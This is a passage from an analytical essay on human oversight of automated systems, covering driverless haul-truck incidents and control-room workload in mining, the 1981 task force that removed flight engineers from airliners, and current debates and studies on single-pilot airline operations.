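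The controller's map showed the intersection and the loop as ready for use, but nobody had put up signs, marked the intersection on the ground or told the drivers what it was for. The water cart's driver could see a truck approaching on a dark road with no visible turning. A screen in the cab could show the truck's planned path, but the driver did not fully understand where it was going. The driver recognised the danger only as the truck was about to turn, and tried to get out of the way.

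The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the cart's driver.

Neither person had a good chance to prevent the collision at the last moment. If the cart was also travelling at 40 km/h, the vehicles were approaching each other at 22 metres a second, so with a two-second delay in an emergency stop, they would have come 44 metres closer before the truck's brakes took hold. The driver could have acted earlier by studying the screen, but that meant looking away from the road. The controller could have held the truck back or warned the driver by radio, but had little reason to, because the order was routine and the map showed a usable road.

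Whoever released the loop for use had the best opportunity to discover that the intersection existed only in the software, since someone could have driven to the spot first. That check would have been verification rather than exception handling, because the system had flagged nothing. The following year, the state's code listed failure to mark a virtual intersection on the ground as a risk mines should consider.

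### What happens when drivers leave

This kind of collision was not unusual. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues sorted 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents reported by Western Australian mines between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group, of 18 cases, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these cases ended in a collision. Several drivers had misread the screen meant to show them the trucks' movements, and one was looking at it instead of the road.

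Another ten trucks lost their grip on wet roads, often because a water cart had sprayed too much. One truck slid on a ramp and stopped against a bank of earth, and engineers found that the truck had operated as designed. A driver might have noticed the wet surface, slowed down and warned the others by radio. The controller depends on someone in the pit to report it, and fewer people are there to do so without truck drivers.

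Even so, the mines appear to be much safer without drivers. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years when driverless trucks were introduced. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at sites with drivers. Both comparisons rely on company records, and other changes at the mines may have helped, but the differences are large. Drivers sometimes caught faults, but they also got tired, made mistakes and were aboard when trucks crashed. Keeping them only as overseers would probably have led to more accidents.

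People still have to approach the trucks, however, and a stopped truck can drive off unexpectedly. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a communications failure at a mine in December 2019 that left two trucks stationary. Two operators went to drive them away. The trucks were in a mode that allowed them to restart, and when staff deactivated the tracking equipment in nearby light vehicles, they also removed the safety bubbles that were holding the trucks in place. Both trucks drove off. One operator had just entered the cab and braked, while the other was about to climb aboard and stepped out of the way.

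Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not notice them. Earlier communications failures may have made the situation seem ordinary. The mine had also let staff override a critical safety control, and they did so without understanding the effect. The regulator recommended that mines assess the risks before letting people override safety controls, define clearly when a truck is safe to approach, and consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. Trucks without cabs, like those at Yimin, avoid the danger of someone climbing aboard, but they cannot be driven away by hand.

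Repairs bring people close to the trucks too. While an electrical worker was working on a loaded truck from a driverless fleet at Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, the truck moved and crushed a parked vehicle, according to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*. Nobody was hurt, and neither autonomous nor remote operation is thought to have caused the movement.

### The controllers' workload

Mine controllers often have too much to do, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators having too little. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed incident reports, earlier interviews and observations of controllers, and examples from particular mines. Several controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found that it made it harder. They answered radios, telephones and people at the door while handling network failures, sliding trucks and breakdowns. Some companies also made them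 write reports on events that the software had already recorded.

A researcher who visited several control rooms often saw controllers work up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break, even to use the toilet. Often nobody was available to relieve them. Mines had trouble finding and training enough controllers, and the resulting workload drove some away, which made the shortage worse. These observations come from a limited number of control rooms, so they do not show how common the problem is.

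Wages alone don't explain the understaffing, because one more controller's post, filled around the clock, would cost $660,000 a year on the figures used above, while 25 driverless trucks save $9 million before shared costs. But the mine keeps that saving whether or not it adds the post, and trained people are scarce.

A supervisor who is busy with one machine can miss danger at another, as happened in a 2019 accident in New South Wales. A trainee was supervising three semi-automatic bulldozers from a remote station when one of them reversed into an excavator that had moved into its lane. The bulldozer hit the excavator repeatedly as it continued toward its programmed position. The trainee was looking into a fault on another bulldozer, whose camera views filled the main screen, while small images at the side showed the excavator in danger. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first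 contact, when it lost traction and the control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt. By the four-part test, the trainee had the information and controls needed to act, but lacked the attention.

Alarms can make this worse. When Northparkes introduced its semi-automatic loaders, operators had to acknowledge frequent fault messages that mattered only to the engineers setting up the system. Operators got so used to the messages that at least one failed to react to a critical error. The mine then cut the number of alarms. The designers also made parts of the display change colour when a loader came too close to a wall or its wheels slipped, so operators could see these problems without having to dismiss another message.

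### Isolation and the loss of pit experience

*Autonomy for whom?* is an exploratory case study by researchers at Luleå University of Technology of how driverless trucks changed people's work at an open-pit mine in northern Sweden. It used balance theory, which looks at how people, their tasks, technology and the organisation fit together. The trucks made work safer and more predictable. Operators had a wider range of tasks but more procedures to follow and less contact with colleagues, which put them at risk of isolation. A single case study cannot show how often that happens elsewhere, or whether isolated operators miss more faults.

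Isolation matters for oversight because controllers depend on other people to describe the pit. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues noted that cooperation may suffer when controllers rarely meet field staff, particularly if the controllers have little experience of working at a mine. A former truck driver may guess from a short radio message that a ramp is becoming slippery, while someone who has only worked in a control room may not. Many of today's controllers used to drive trucks or operate drills, but mines without drivers will not produce more people with that background.

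The Swedish case study was part of Erik Lund's doctoral thesis, described in Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026). Lund concluded that operators were becoming more central, but that developers tended to overlook their needs. *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund and Johansson, 2024) reports an earlier part of the research, five workshops with people developing mining technology. The results suggested that many critical functions would remain under human control. This reflects developers' expectations rather than what mines will choose to pay for, and an operator can be central to a system that employs far fewer people than before.

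In some underground coal mines, automation has moved two members of each crew from the coal face to a control room on the surface. Miners take turns working in the two places on different shifts, which maintains their practical knowledge of the work underground and reduces their time at screens. This resembles Bainbridge's proposal for regular periods of manual control, but it works only while the mine has enough underground jobs to rotate people through.

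## The flight engineer, removed from airliners in the 1980s

Airlines have already eliminated one job that consisted mainly of watching a machine. Until the 1980s, most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines and other systems. Automatic monitoring then made it possible to fly without one, and manufacturers stopped designing new airliners that needed a flight engineer.

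The flight engineer usually faced a panel on the side wall of the cockpit, with gauges and switches for fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The engineer moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced, dealt with failed generators and pumps, and helped the pilots through emergency checklists. The engineer also watched for other aircraft and for pilots' mistakes.

The flight engineer's job met most of the four-part test for real oversight. Engineers could see the state of each system, used their skills on every flight and could correct many faults themselves. Their authority was weak, because the captain made the decisions. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. The engineer warned that fuel was running low, but the captain kept circling until the engines stopped, and ten people died in the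 crash.

### How rules and contracts kept the third seat

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's job to 1933, when Pan American began carrying mechanics on some aircraft to make repairs in flight or at remote stops. By 1947, US airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed anyone for those duties. But in 1948, after a series of accidents, the regulator of the time required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes).

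The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began judging each new design by how much work it gave the crew. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Labour contracts kept a third person in some of those cockpits. In 1970 arbitrators required three people on United's 737s, and three other airlines accepted the same arrangement. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two, citing Hawaii's good weather and light traffic. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and the dispute lasted until 1979.

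The 737 flew with two people at one airline and three at another, so rules, rather than the aircraft itself, required the third crew member. The Christian Science Monitor's *Storm over crew sizes rattles troubled airline industry* reported that a third crew member raised an airline's operating costs by 3% to 5%. Western Airlines spent an extra $4 million in one year because it had to fly its 737s with three pilots. American manufacturers also wanted smaller crews because foreign competitors were offering aircraft already certified abroad for two.

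### What the new cockpits took over

Designers eliminated some of the engineer's tasks, for example by having a system switch to its backup automatically, and moved the remaining controls and warnings to where both pilots could reach and see them. The DC-9 of 1965 already had this layout. On the DC-9-80, a longer version that the FAA certified in August 1980, ten further changes reduced the pilots' workload, nine of them by eliminating a task.

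The Boeing 757 and 767 went further by replacing many dials with screens. Aircraft Commerce's *Owner's & Operator's Guide* credits their engine indication and crew alerting system, or EICAS, with helping operators do without the engineer's station. The system's computers compare readings from around the aircraft with set limits. If oil pressure falls too low, a message appears on a central screen, with a colour and sound that depend on how urgent the problem is. The pilots then follow a checklist.

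An engineer scanning dials might notice a needle drifting before it reached a limit, while pilots who rely on alerts may learn of the problem only afterwards. The unions made a similar objection, arguing that pilots in the new cockpits would not always have the system readings in view. But the computer checks every reading continuously, and Bainbridge thought people could not keep up that kind of watching for long.

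The new equipment also had to work reliably. Boeing predicted that the electronic flight instruments on the 757 and 767 would average 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the electromechanical ones on its 747. This improvement was modest, so much of the protection came from duplicate systems that could take over when one failed.

### The President's Task Force

The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, challenged the FAA's approval of the DC-9-80 and threatened a walkout for 2 March 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement to appoint a task force averted the walkout. On 5 March, President Reagan named former FAA head John McLucas, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Air Force general Howard Leaf to the task force and gave them 120 days.

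They held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights and tried Boeing's 767 simulator. Teams drawn largely from NASA and the Air Force reviewed earlier studies and analysed accident records. In 1980, two-person crews already flew about 24% of the scheduled US airline fleet and made 42% of its passenger departures. The country's certified airlines had no fatal passenger accident that year.

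As *How Many Pilots?* summarises their position, the unions argued that three crew members were safer than two, but did not generally claim that two were unsafe. A third person could look for other aircraft, catch mistakes, handle radio calls and problems in the cabin, and help if a pilot collapsed. The unions also argued that automation could add to the pilots' mental work, which the manufacturers' tests did not measure. Those tests mostly timed physical tasks and asked test pilots for their opinions.

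Manufacturers and airlines replied that the new systems were reliable and left an engineer with too little to do. They argued that a bored engineer might distract the pilots with conversation, and that airlines could stop any interruptions from cabin crew or company radio calls without hiring someone to handle them. Some supporters of two-person crews also argued that they were safer than three-person crews, because two people coordinate more easily.

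McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that either side cared only about money. They reasoned that unnecessary crew costs could ruin the airlines that employed the pilots, while crashes would destroy the manufacturers' sales and could kill their executives. The argument is fair, but the two sides still had different interests, because the companies would keep the savings from a smaller crew and the engineers would lose their jobs. Each side could therefore sincerely read uncertain evidence in its own favour. Habit also mattered, since pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to flying in pairs saw no difference.

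The unanimous report of 2 July 1981 found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety." It concluded the same about the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 as designed, although they still had to pass their certification tests.

### What the accident figures could show

The Task Force analysed 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. The table lists 74 of them as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

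| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on the 747, which have little to do with crew size. Three-person crews look better in the last row because their flights were longer, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9. Most accidents happen near airports, so the extra hours of a long flight add little risk. The Task Force therefore preferred to count departures.

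The results also depended on which accidents were counted. The FAA had found a lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently, it excluded 50 accidents that the agency had included, and the two-person rate became slightly higher, though not significantly. The Task Force was also unpersuaded by Boeing's claim that two-person aircraft had a better record. In many accidents, a third person would have had no time to act or nothing to add to what the captain already knew.

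Some evidence did support the unions. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a voluntary, confidential system run by NASA. The Task Force agreed that, in those reports, two-person crews probably strayed from their assigned altitude more often and had more trouble with distractions. It gave this evidence limited weight because the reports were unverified and there was no matching difference in accidents or recorded violations. But accidents are so rare that they might not reveal a modest increase in smaller errors.

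Evidence on whether the third crew member helped spot danger was mixed. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share, even though the engineer had the worst view. But in 12 approach and landing accidents involving three-person crews, the third person had warned the pilot about a departure from the proper flight path in only 2. Those accidents exclude every flight on which a warning prevented a crash, so they probably understate how useful engineers were.

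The risk of a crew member becoming incapacitated was a weaker argument for a third person than it sounds. The Task Force found 59 cases of in-flight incapacitation between 1971 and 1980, 49 of them on aircraft with three-person crews. A larger crew has more people who can fall ill, and if the engineer collapsed, a pilot might have to leave the controls to operate the side panel. No known case had caused a fatal accident on a US scheduled airline, whatever the size of the crew.

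The report concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person ones, but the figures do not quite establish that. The crew-related rates in the table differ by 0.27 accidents per million departures. Two-person crews were making roughly 1.7 million departures a year in the United States, so even if crew size had caused a difference of that size, it would have meant only about one accident every two years. Ten years of data could easily miss an effect that small, in either direction.

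Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, and the Task Force also considered pilots' complaints that these sometimes included the automation that had justified the smaller crew. It found that the DC-9-80's tests had covered this adequately, but recommended testing combinations of failures when deciding the crew size of future aircraft.

### Rebuilding the first 767s

Boeing had to plan the 767 before the dispute was settled. Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck* explains that the company wanted at least the option of a two-person cockpit, to save weight and operating costs, and was planning three layouts by the end of 1978. United, the first customer, had asked for three seats. In mid-1981 Boeing still expected to certify the three-person version in July 1982 and the two-person version seven months later.

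After the Task Force reported, nearly every customer wanted a two-seat cockpit, but Boeing had already started building aircraft with three seats. About 30 needed conversion, according to Hamilton (2026) in *The 767*. Workers removed the engineer's station, rearranged the cockpit and installed new electronics. The similarity of the two versions must have helped. Klansnic and Dittenberger reported in *Boeing 757/767 Commonality Design Philosophy* that the two shared 75% of the replaceable units in the flight management system.

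The only available price for the conversion comes from a contributor to an aviation forum thread, *UAL Thinking???*, who recalled it as roughly $500,000 per aircraft and said airlines expected to recover this in less than two years. That implies savings of more than $250,000 a year for each aircraft. These figures come from one person's memory, but even if the conversion had cost four times as much, the same yearly saving would have covered it within eight years, and airliners often fly for more than twenty. Airlines could also save on training, because the 757 and 767 cockpits were so similar that the same pilots could fly both.

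Ansett, an Australian airline, took its 767s with a flight engineer's station because of union demands, and flew them with three-person cockpit crews for 15 years, according to TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767*. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that Eastern Air Lines had also agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on its 757s, but the plan did not last.

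Flight engineers stayed much longer on older aircraft such as the Boeing 727. A manufacturer can spread the cost of designing a two-person cockpit over hundreds of new aircraft, but refitting an old aircraft means replacing equipment that still works, with fewer years left to recover the cost. Most airlines therefore kept their engineers until they retired the aircraft, so cost rather than technical capability preserved those jobs. FedEx, however, rebuilt many of its DC-10 freighters with two-person cockpits from the late 1990s.

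### Safety after the engineers left

Flying became much safer as airlines removed flight engineers. The pilots' union, which had fought to keep the third crew member, now treats two pilots as the proper standard. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in the union's magazine, Freeze calls the present the safest period in commercial passenger aviation and says the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe.

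This record rules out a large increase in accidents, but it doesn't show the effect of crew size alone because so much else changed. Engines became more reliable, and airlines trained crews to speak up and captains to listen, partly because of accidents like the one at Portland. New instruments warned pilots about high ground. By the end of 1993, large US airliners also had to carry collision-avoidance equipment, which took over part of the lookout more than a decade after the Task Force had decided that a third person wasn't needed for it. Three-person crews flew the oldest aircraft, which would probably have had more accidents whatever the crew size. A fair comparison would need large numbers of the same aircraft flying similar routes with two people and with three, and almost no airline operated that way after 1981.

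Flight engineers did useful oversight, but they lost their jobs once equipment could do most of the monitoring for less than their wages. Removing them did not make flying noticeably more dangerous. However, two pilots stayed in the cockpit to read the alerts, question each other and take over when the equipment failed, so this history is much weaker evidence about current proposals to remove one of them.

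Airlines also lost a training post. In the role's final years, many flight engineers in the United States were junior pilots waiting for promotion. NYCAviation describes the seat as a good place to learn, because newcomers could watch two experienced pilots at work before having to make a co-pilot's decisions. New airline pilots now start as co-pilots.

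## The second airline pilot

When airlines removed the flight engineer, they kept two pilots. American rules still require at least two on every large airliner. European rules require two on any commercial flight in a jet, or in a propeller aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

The second pilot's job therefore exists because a rule requires it. Where no rule applies, owners often do without one, and many small jets and turboprops fly with a single pilot. Some airlines would probably do the same if they could, because the second pilot costs money and a machine already does most of the flying. But single-pilot flying in a six-seat jet is poor evidence about what would be safe in an airliner with 300 people aboard. The rule remains partly because nobody has shown that one pilot with the available equipment would be as safe as two, so the job may also exist because automation can't yet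 replace the second pilot.

### How two pilots check each other

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. Flying mostly means giving instructions to the autopilot. Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 11,000 feet, and the pilot who is flying dials in 10,000. The monitoring pilot, who heard the same clearance, looks at the dial and points out the mistake. This check is verification rather than exception handling, because without it the autopilot would descend to 10,000 feet as instructed and give no warning.

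A pilot flying alone must check their own entries. If they misheard the clearance, they will compare the dial with the same wrong number. Suppose a pilot gets one entry in 1,000 wrong. If a colleague catches 90% of those mistakes, one entry in 10,000 stays wrong. If the pilot's own second look catches half, one in 2,000 does. These figures are invented, and two real pilots' errors are not fully independent, since they read the same displays and may be equally tired.

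### One pilot during cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed two ways to use fewer pilots. In the more modest one, extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one flies alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps.

The savings would come from long flights. US rules let two pilots fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. Longer flights need a third pilot, and flights of more than 13 hours need a fourth, so that pilots can take turns to rest while two stay in the cockpit. If only one had to stay, an airline could carry fewer relief pilots. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to start flying the A350 this way in 2025, but European rules still don't allow it.

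An aircraft that flies 4,500 hours a year needs roughly five to six pilots to fill one relief seat, if each flies 800 hours. At $250,000 each, including benefits, they cost about $1.4 million a year. New cockpit equipment and training would pay for themselves if they cost less than that.

Most published estimates are for removing both pilots rather than one. In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that aircraft with no pilots could save the industry about $35 billion a year, mostly in pilot costs. Removing one of two pilots would probably save less than half of that, because the captain, who earns more, would stay. The Air Line Pilots Association argued in a 2019 white paper that the cost of new aircraft systems, ground staff and secure data links would offset the savings. The union has an interest in that conclusion, but those costs are real, and UBS's figure doesn't show how large they would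 be.

A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives some support to the union's doubts. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected new costs for equipment, procedures and training, but no economic benefit unless regulators also allowed longer working hours. They found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Without that change, airlines would pay the new costs and still need relief pilots on long flights, though their pilots could sleep more.

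### One pilot for the whole flight

The second proposal would leave one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. A companion report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considers several ways to do this. An airline could simply fly today's airliners with one pilot, but the researchers reject this because that would mean accepting the lower safety standard of small aircraft. A flight attendant trained as a backup would have trouble keeping up the necessary skills, and most cargo flights don't carry flight attendants.

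The remaining options for replacing the co-pilot are automation and a pilot on the ground. A ground pilot who supported a single flight throughout would save nothing, because the airline would still employ two pilots for that flight. The two would also find it harder to talk to each other. The airline would save only if each ground pilot covered several flights and helped whichever one needed it. With five flights per ground pilot, it would save four fifths of the co-pilots' flying hours, but it would have to pay for the equipment.

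The hardest problem is what happens if the only pilot collapses. Aviation doctors have a "1% rule" for deciding who is fit to fly in a two-pilot crew. It accepts a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, or about one in a million for each hour. The reasoning behind the rule treats incapacitation as dangerous only during the tenth of a flight closest to the ground, and assumes that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft once in 100 such cases:

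1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

With one pilot aboard, an incapacitation during the cruise is dangerous too, so the factor of one tenth no longer applies. To keep the risk at one in a billion, the automatic system would have to land the aircraft safely in all but one of every 1,000 incapacitations. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that can choose an airport and land. An airliner would need one that also worked during take-off and in bad weather, and that could detect when the pilot was unfit to fly.

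Rutten and colleagues point out that, in practice, such an aircraft would have to be able to fly by itself. The pilot would be there to make decisions nobody had foreseen, and would spend most of the flight monitoring. This is close to the job Bainbridge described, with no colleague to share it.

American accident data from the 1980s suggest how much the second pilot matters. Investigators recorded 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely each time. In charter and other on-demand flying, they recorded 32 cases, all on flights with one pilot, and 32 deaths. The data probably exaggerate the contrast, because a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers may never report it.

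### What the European study tested

The Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out the EASA study. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator and one in an A350 simulator. They then compared what a normal crew would do with what a pilot alone in the cruise could do in 25 situations, from a routine handover to a fuel leak or an unruly passenger. A solo shift in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, including the time for the other pilot to wake up and receive a briefing.

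In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice sweating or a strange answer and ask a question, while a camera that tracks eyelids may fail in bright sunlight or if the pilot wears sunglasses. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, they would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times the average in the simulation.

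Sudden collapse is also rarer than subtle incapacitation, which airline pilots in the survey reported noticing in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That is some 2,000 times the rate the 1% rule allows for sudden incapacitation. The survey didn't define subtle incapacitation, and many answers probably describe ordinary exhaustion, but exhaustion still matters when nobody else in the cockpit is awake.

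Four fifths of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the solo shift, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored throughout, so ordinary cruise flying gave them too little to do.

Sleep inertia impairs a person's thinking after waking, for up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. Procedures could forbid the waking pilot to fly or make decisions during that time, but most pilots in the A350 experiment had difficulty following such a procedure. A captain who wakes to an emergency is unlikely to wait. Some emergencies also leave no time to wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask.

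During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Equipment can check some predictable steps, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague's judgement in cross-checking decisions like this one.

Toilet breaks were also a problem. Healthy pilots need one every little more than two hours on average, and the solo pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that. A pilot who could not wait would leave someone who had just woken up in charge of the aircraft.

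Some evidence did favor the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo shift as in normal flight. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part.

### What the finding establishes

Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the project concluded equivalent safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit design. The study did not measure an accident rate for solo flying, and could not have done so with two simulator experiments.

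It also says little about the cockpits manufacturers have in mind. Manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with failures, but didn't explain how those systems would work, so the researchers could not judge whether they would be good enough. A manufacturer could reasonably reply that its design has not had a fair test, though it is also the manufacturer's job to supply the evidence. The President's Task Force, by contrast, had actual cockpits to examine in 1981.

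EASA has since given new cockpit equipment priority over smaller crews. Its safety plan of January 2025 had already called for better cockpit technology before any proposal for single-pilot flying. In the longer term, the agency foresees a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' alertness and protects against security threats. Airlines would first have to use these systems with two pilots aboard, and regulators would judge the systems on that experience. This order is sensible because a system that fails to detect a sleeping pilot does much less harm when another pilot is in the next seat.

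EASA is separately writing rules for AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to more advanced automation, including operations where the human is remote or absent. Neither the proposals nor the guidance permits an airliner to fly with one pilot, but they start to define what evidence would be required to replace the second pilot with a machine.

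### The Lufthansa flight of February 2024

Airliners already fly with one pilot in the cockpit for a few minutes at a time, whenever the other goes to the toilet. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville was cruising over Spain with 199 passengers and six crew. The captain discussed the weather with the first officer, who seemed well, and left the cockpit at about 10:31 UTC. Very soon afterwards, the first officer had a seizure.

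According to the official report by CIAIAC, Spain's civil aviation accident investigation authority, the autopilot was on and kept the aircraft stable, even though the first officer moved some controls unintentionally. The cockpit voice recorder picked up sounds consistent with a sudden illness, but nobody was listening at the time. An air traffic controller called three times and got no answer.

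When the captain came back, the normal door code only sounded a buzzer in the cockpit. The captain tried it five times, and a flight attendant tried to reach the first officer by intercom. The captain then entered an emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless someone inside blocks it. The first officer, pale and sweating, managed to open the door before the delay ran out. The captain took over and diverted to Madrid. The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with no pilot in control, according to *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025).

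The seizure came from an undiagnosed neurological condition, according to *Single Pilot Operations?* by BAAI, Malta's air accident investigation bureau. Better medical screening might not have found it, so an airline cannot rely on screening to make a lone pilot safe.

Both sides of the argument about smaller crews can cite this case. The autopilot flew safely for ten minutes without help, which supports the manufacturers' view that cruise is the easiest part of a flight to automate. But it could not detect that the pilot was unconscious, and the people who could have found out were locked out of the cockpit. The captain was awake and a few steps away. Under the cruise proposal, the captain might have been asleep and would have had to take over while groggy.

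A flight attendant in the cockpit would have shortened the delay. The attendant couldn't have flown the A321, but could have opened the door within seconds. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) notes that Lufthansa once required a flight attendant to stay in the cockpit whenever a pilot left. Airlines adopted that practice after the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain. Lufthansa later dropped it. CIAIAC recommended that EASA tell airlines about the A321 incident so they could reconsider the risk of leaving one pilot alone.

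### The FAA requires a second pilot again

Crew sizes have mostly gone down since the 1940s, but in September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let a single pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets. The withdrawal affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

Cessna had certified these jets under Part 25, the strict standards for transport aircraft, with a crew of two. It certified some closely related Citations under Part 23, the standards for smaller aircraft, and one pilot may fly those if the aircraft has certain extra equipment. In 1984 the FAA began to let one pilot fly the Part 25 models too, if that pilot completed special training and checks. The training was the main substitute for the second pilot. The FAA wanted to give operators more flexibility and lower their costs, and it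 had no data showing that safety would suffer.

The training that substituted for a second pilot had deteriorated by the time the FAA began a review in 2024. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports incomplete records, training in devices that the exemptions didn't allow, and examiners who had falsified checks. Of the 14 training providers reviewed in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The arrangement itself was also weak, because the exemption belonged to the training provider, which had nothing more to do with the pilot after the course, so a pilot might not know that the exemption had ended.

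The FAA also cited two accidents. In May 2025 a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people aboard and injuring eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025 another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven people, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that the captain's son, who was aboard, held a private pilot's certificate but was not qualified to act as the required second pilot. Investigators have not determined the cause of either accident, so it is not yet known whether a second pilot would have prevented them.

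The agency's statistical case is weaker than its case about training. Over 18 years, single-pilot Part 25 Citations had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as single-pilot Part 23 Citations. Neither group had a second pilot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding one. The Part 23 group also includes newer designs, which may be easier to fly. And accidents per aircraft depend on how much each aircraft flies. If the Part 25 jets flew twice as many hours a year as the Part 23 jets, the two groups would have about the same accident rate per hour, and if they flew half as many, the Part 25 rate would be about four times as high.

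FAA head Bryan Bedford said in October that single-pilot Citations under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). This comparison is more useful than the one in the notice, but checking it would require the underlying figures.

*Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the National Business Aviation Association and Citation Jet Pilots, asked for those figures and for a pause of at least 90 days. They objected that the FAA had not notified operators directly and had punished compliant pilots along with the rest. Bedford conceded that the agency could have worked better with the industry. By late October the FAA was willing to consider extra training combined with approved changes to the aircraft, but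 *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) found no policy change or timetable.

The objections have some merit, particularly about the data. But the falsified checks alone justify some action, because the FAA had allowed a single pilot only on condition that the checks were genuine. An airline that replaced its second pilot with training, ground support or new equipment would face the same danger on a larger scale. The substitute could deteriorate for years before anyone noticed, and the airline would still save money every month.

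### Small freighters

The financial case for removing a pilot is stronger for small cargo aircraft. A Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that many companies use to fly parcels to small towns, carries about 1.4 tonnes at 300 km/h. A pilot who costs $100 an hour adds 24 cents to the cost of carrying a tonne one kilometre. On a large freighter carrying 100 tonnes at 900 km/h, two pilots who together cost $600 an hour add less than one cent. These wages are illustrative, but the gap is too wide for the exact figures to matter much.

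Caravans usually fly with one pilot, so automating them would remove the last person aboard. No passengers would be at risk, but people on the ground and in other aircraft would be.

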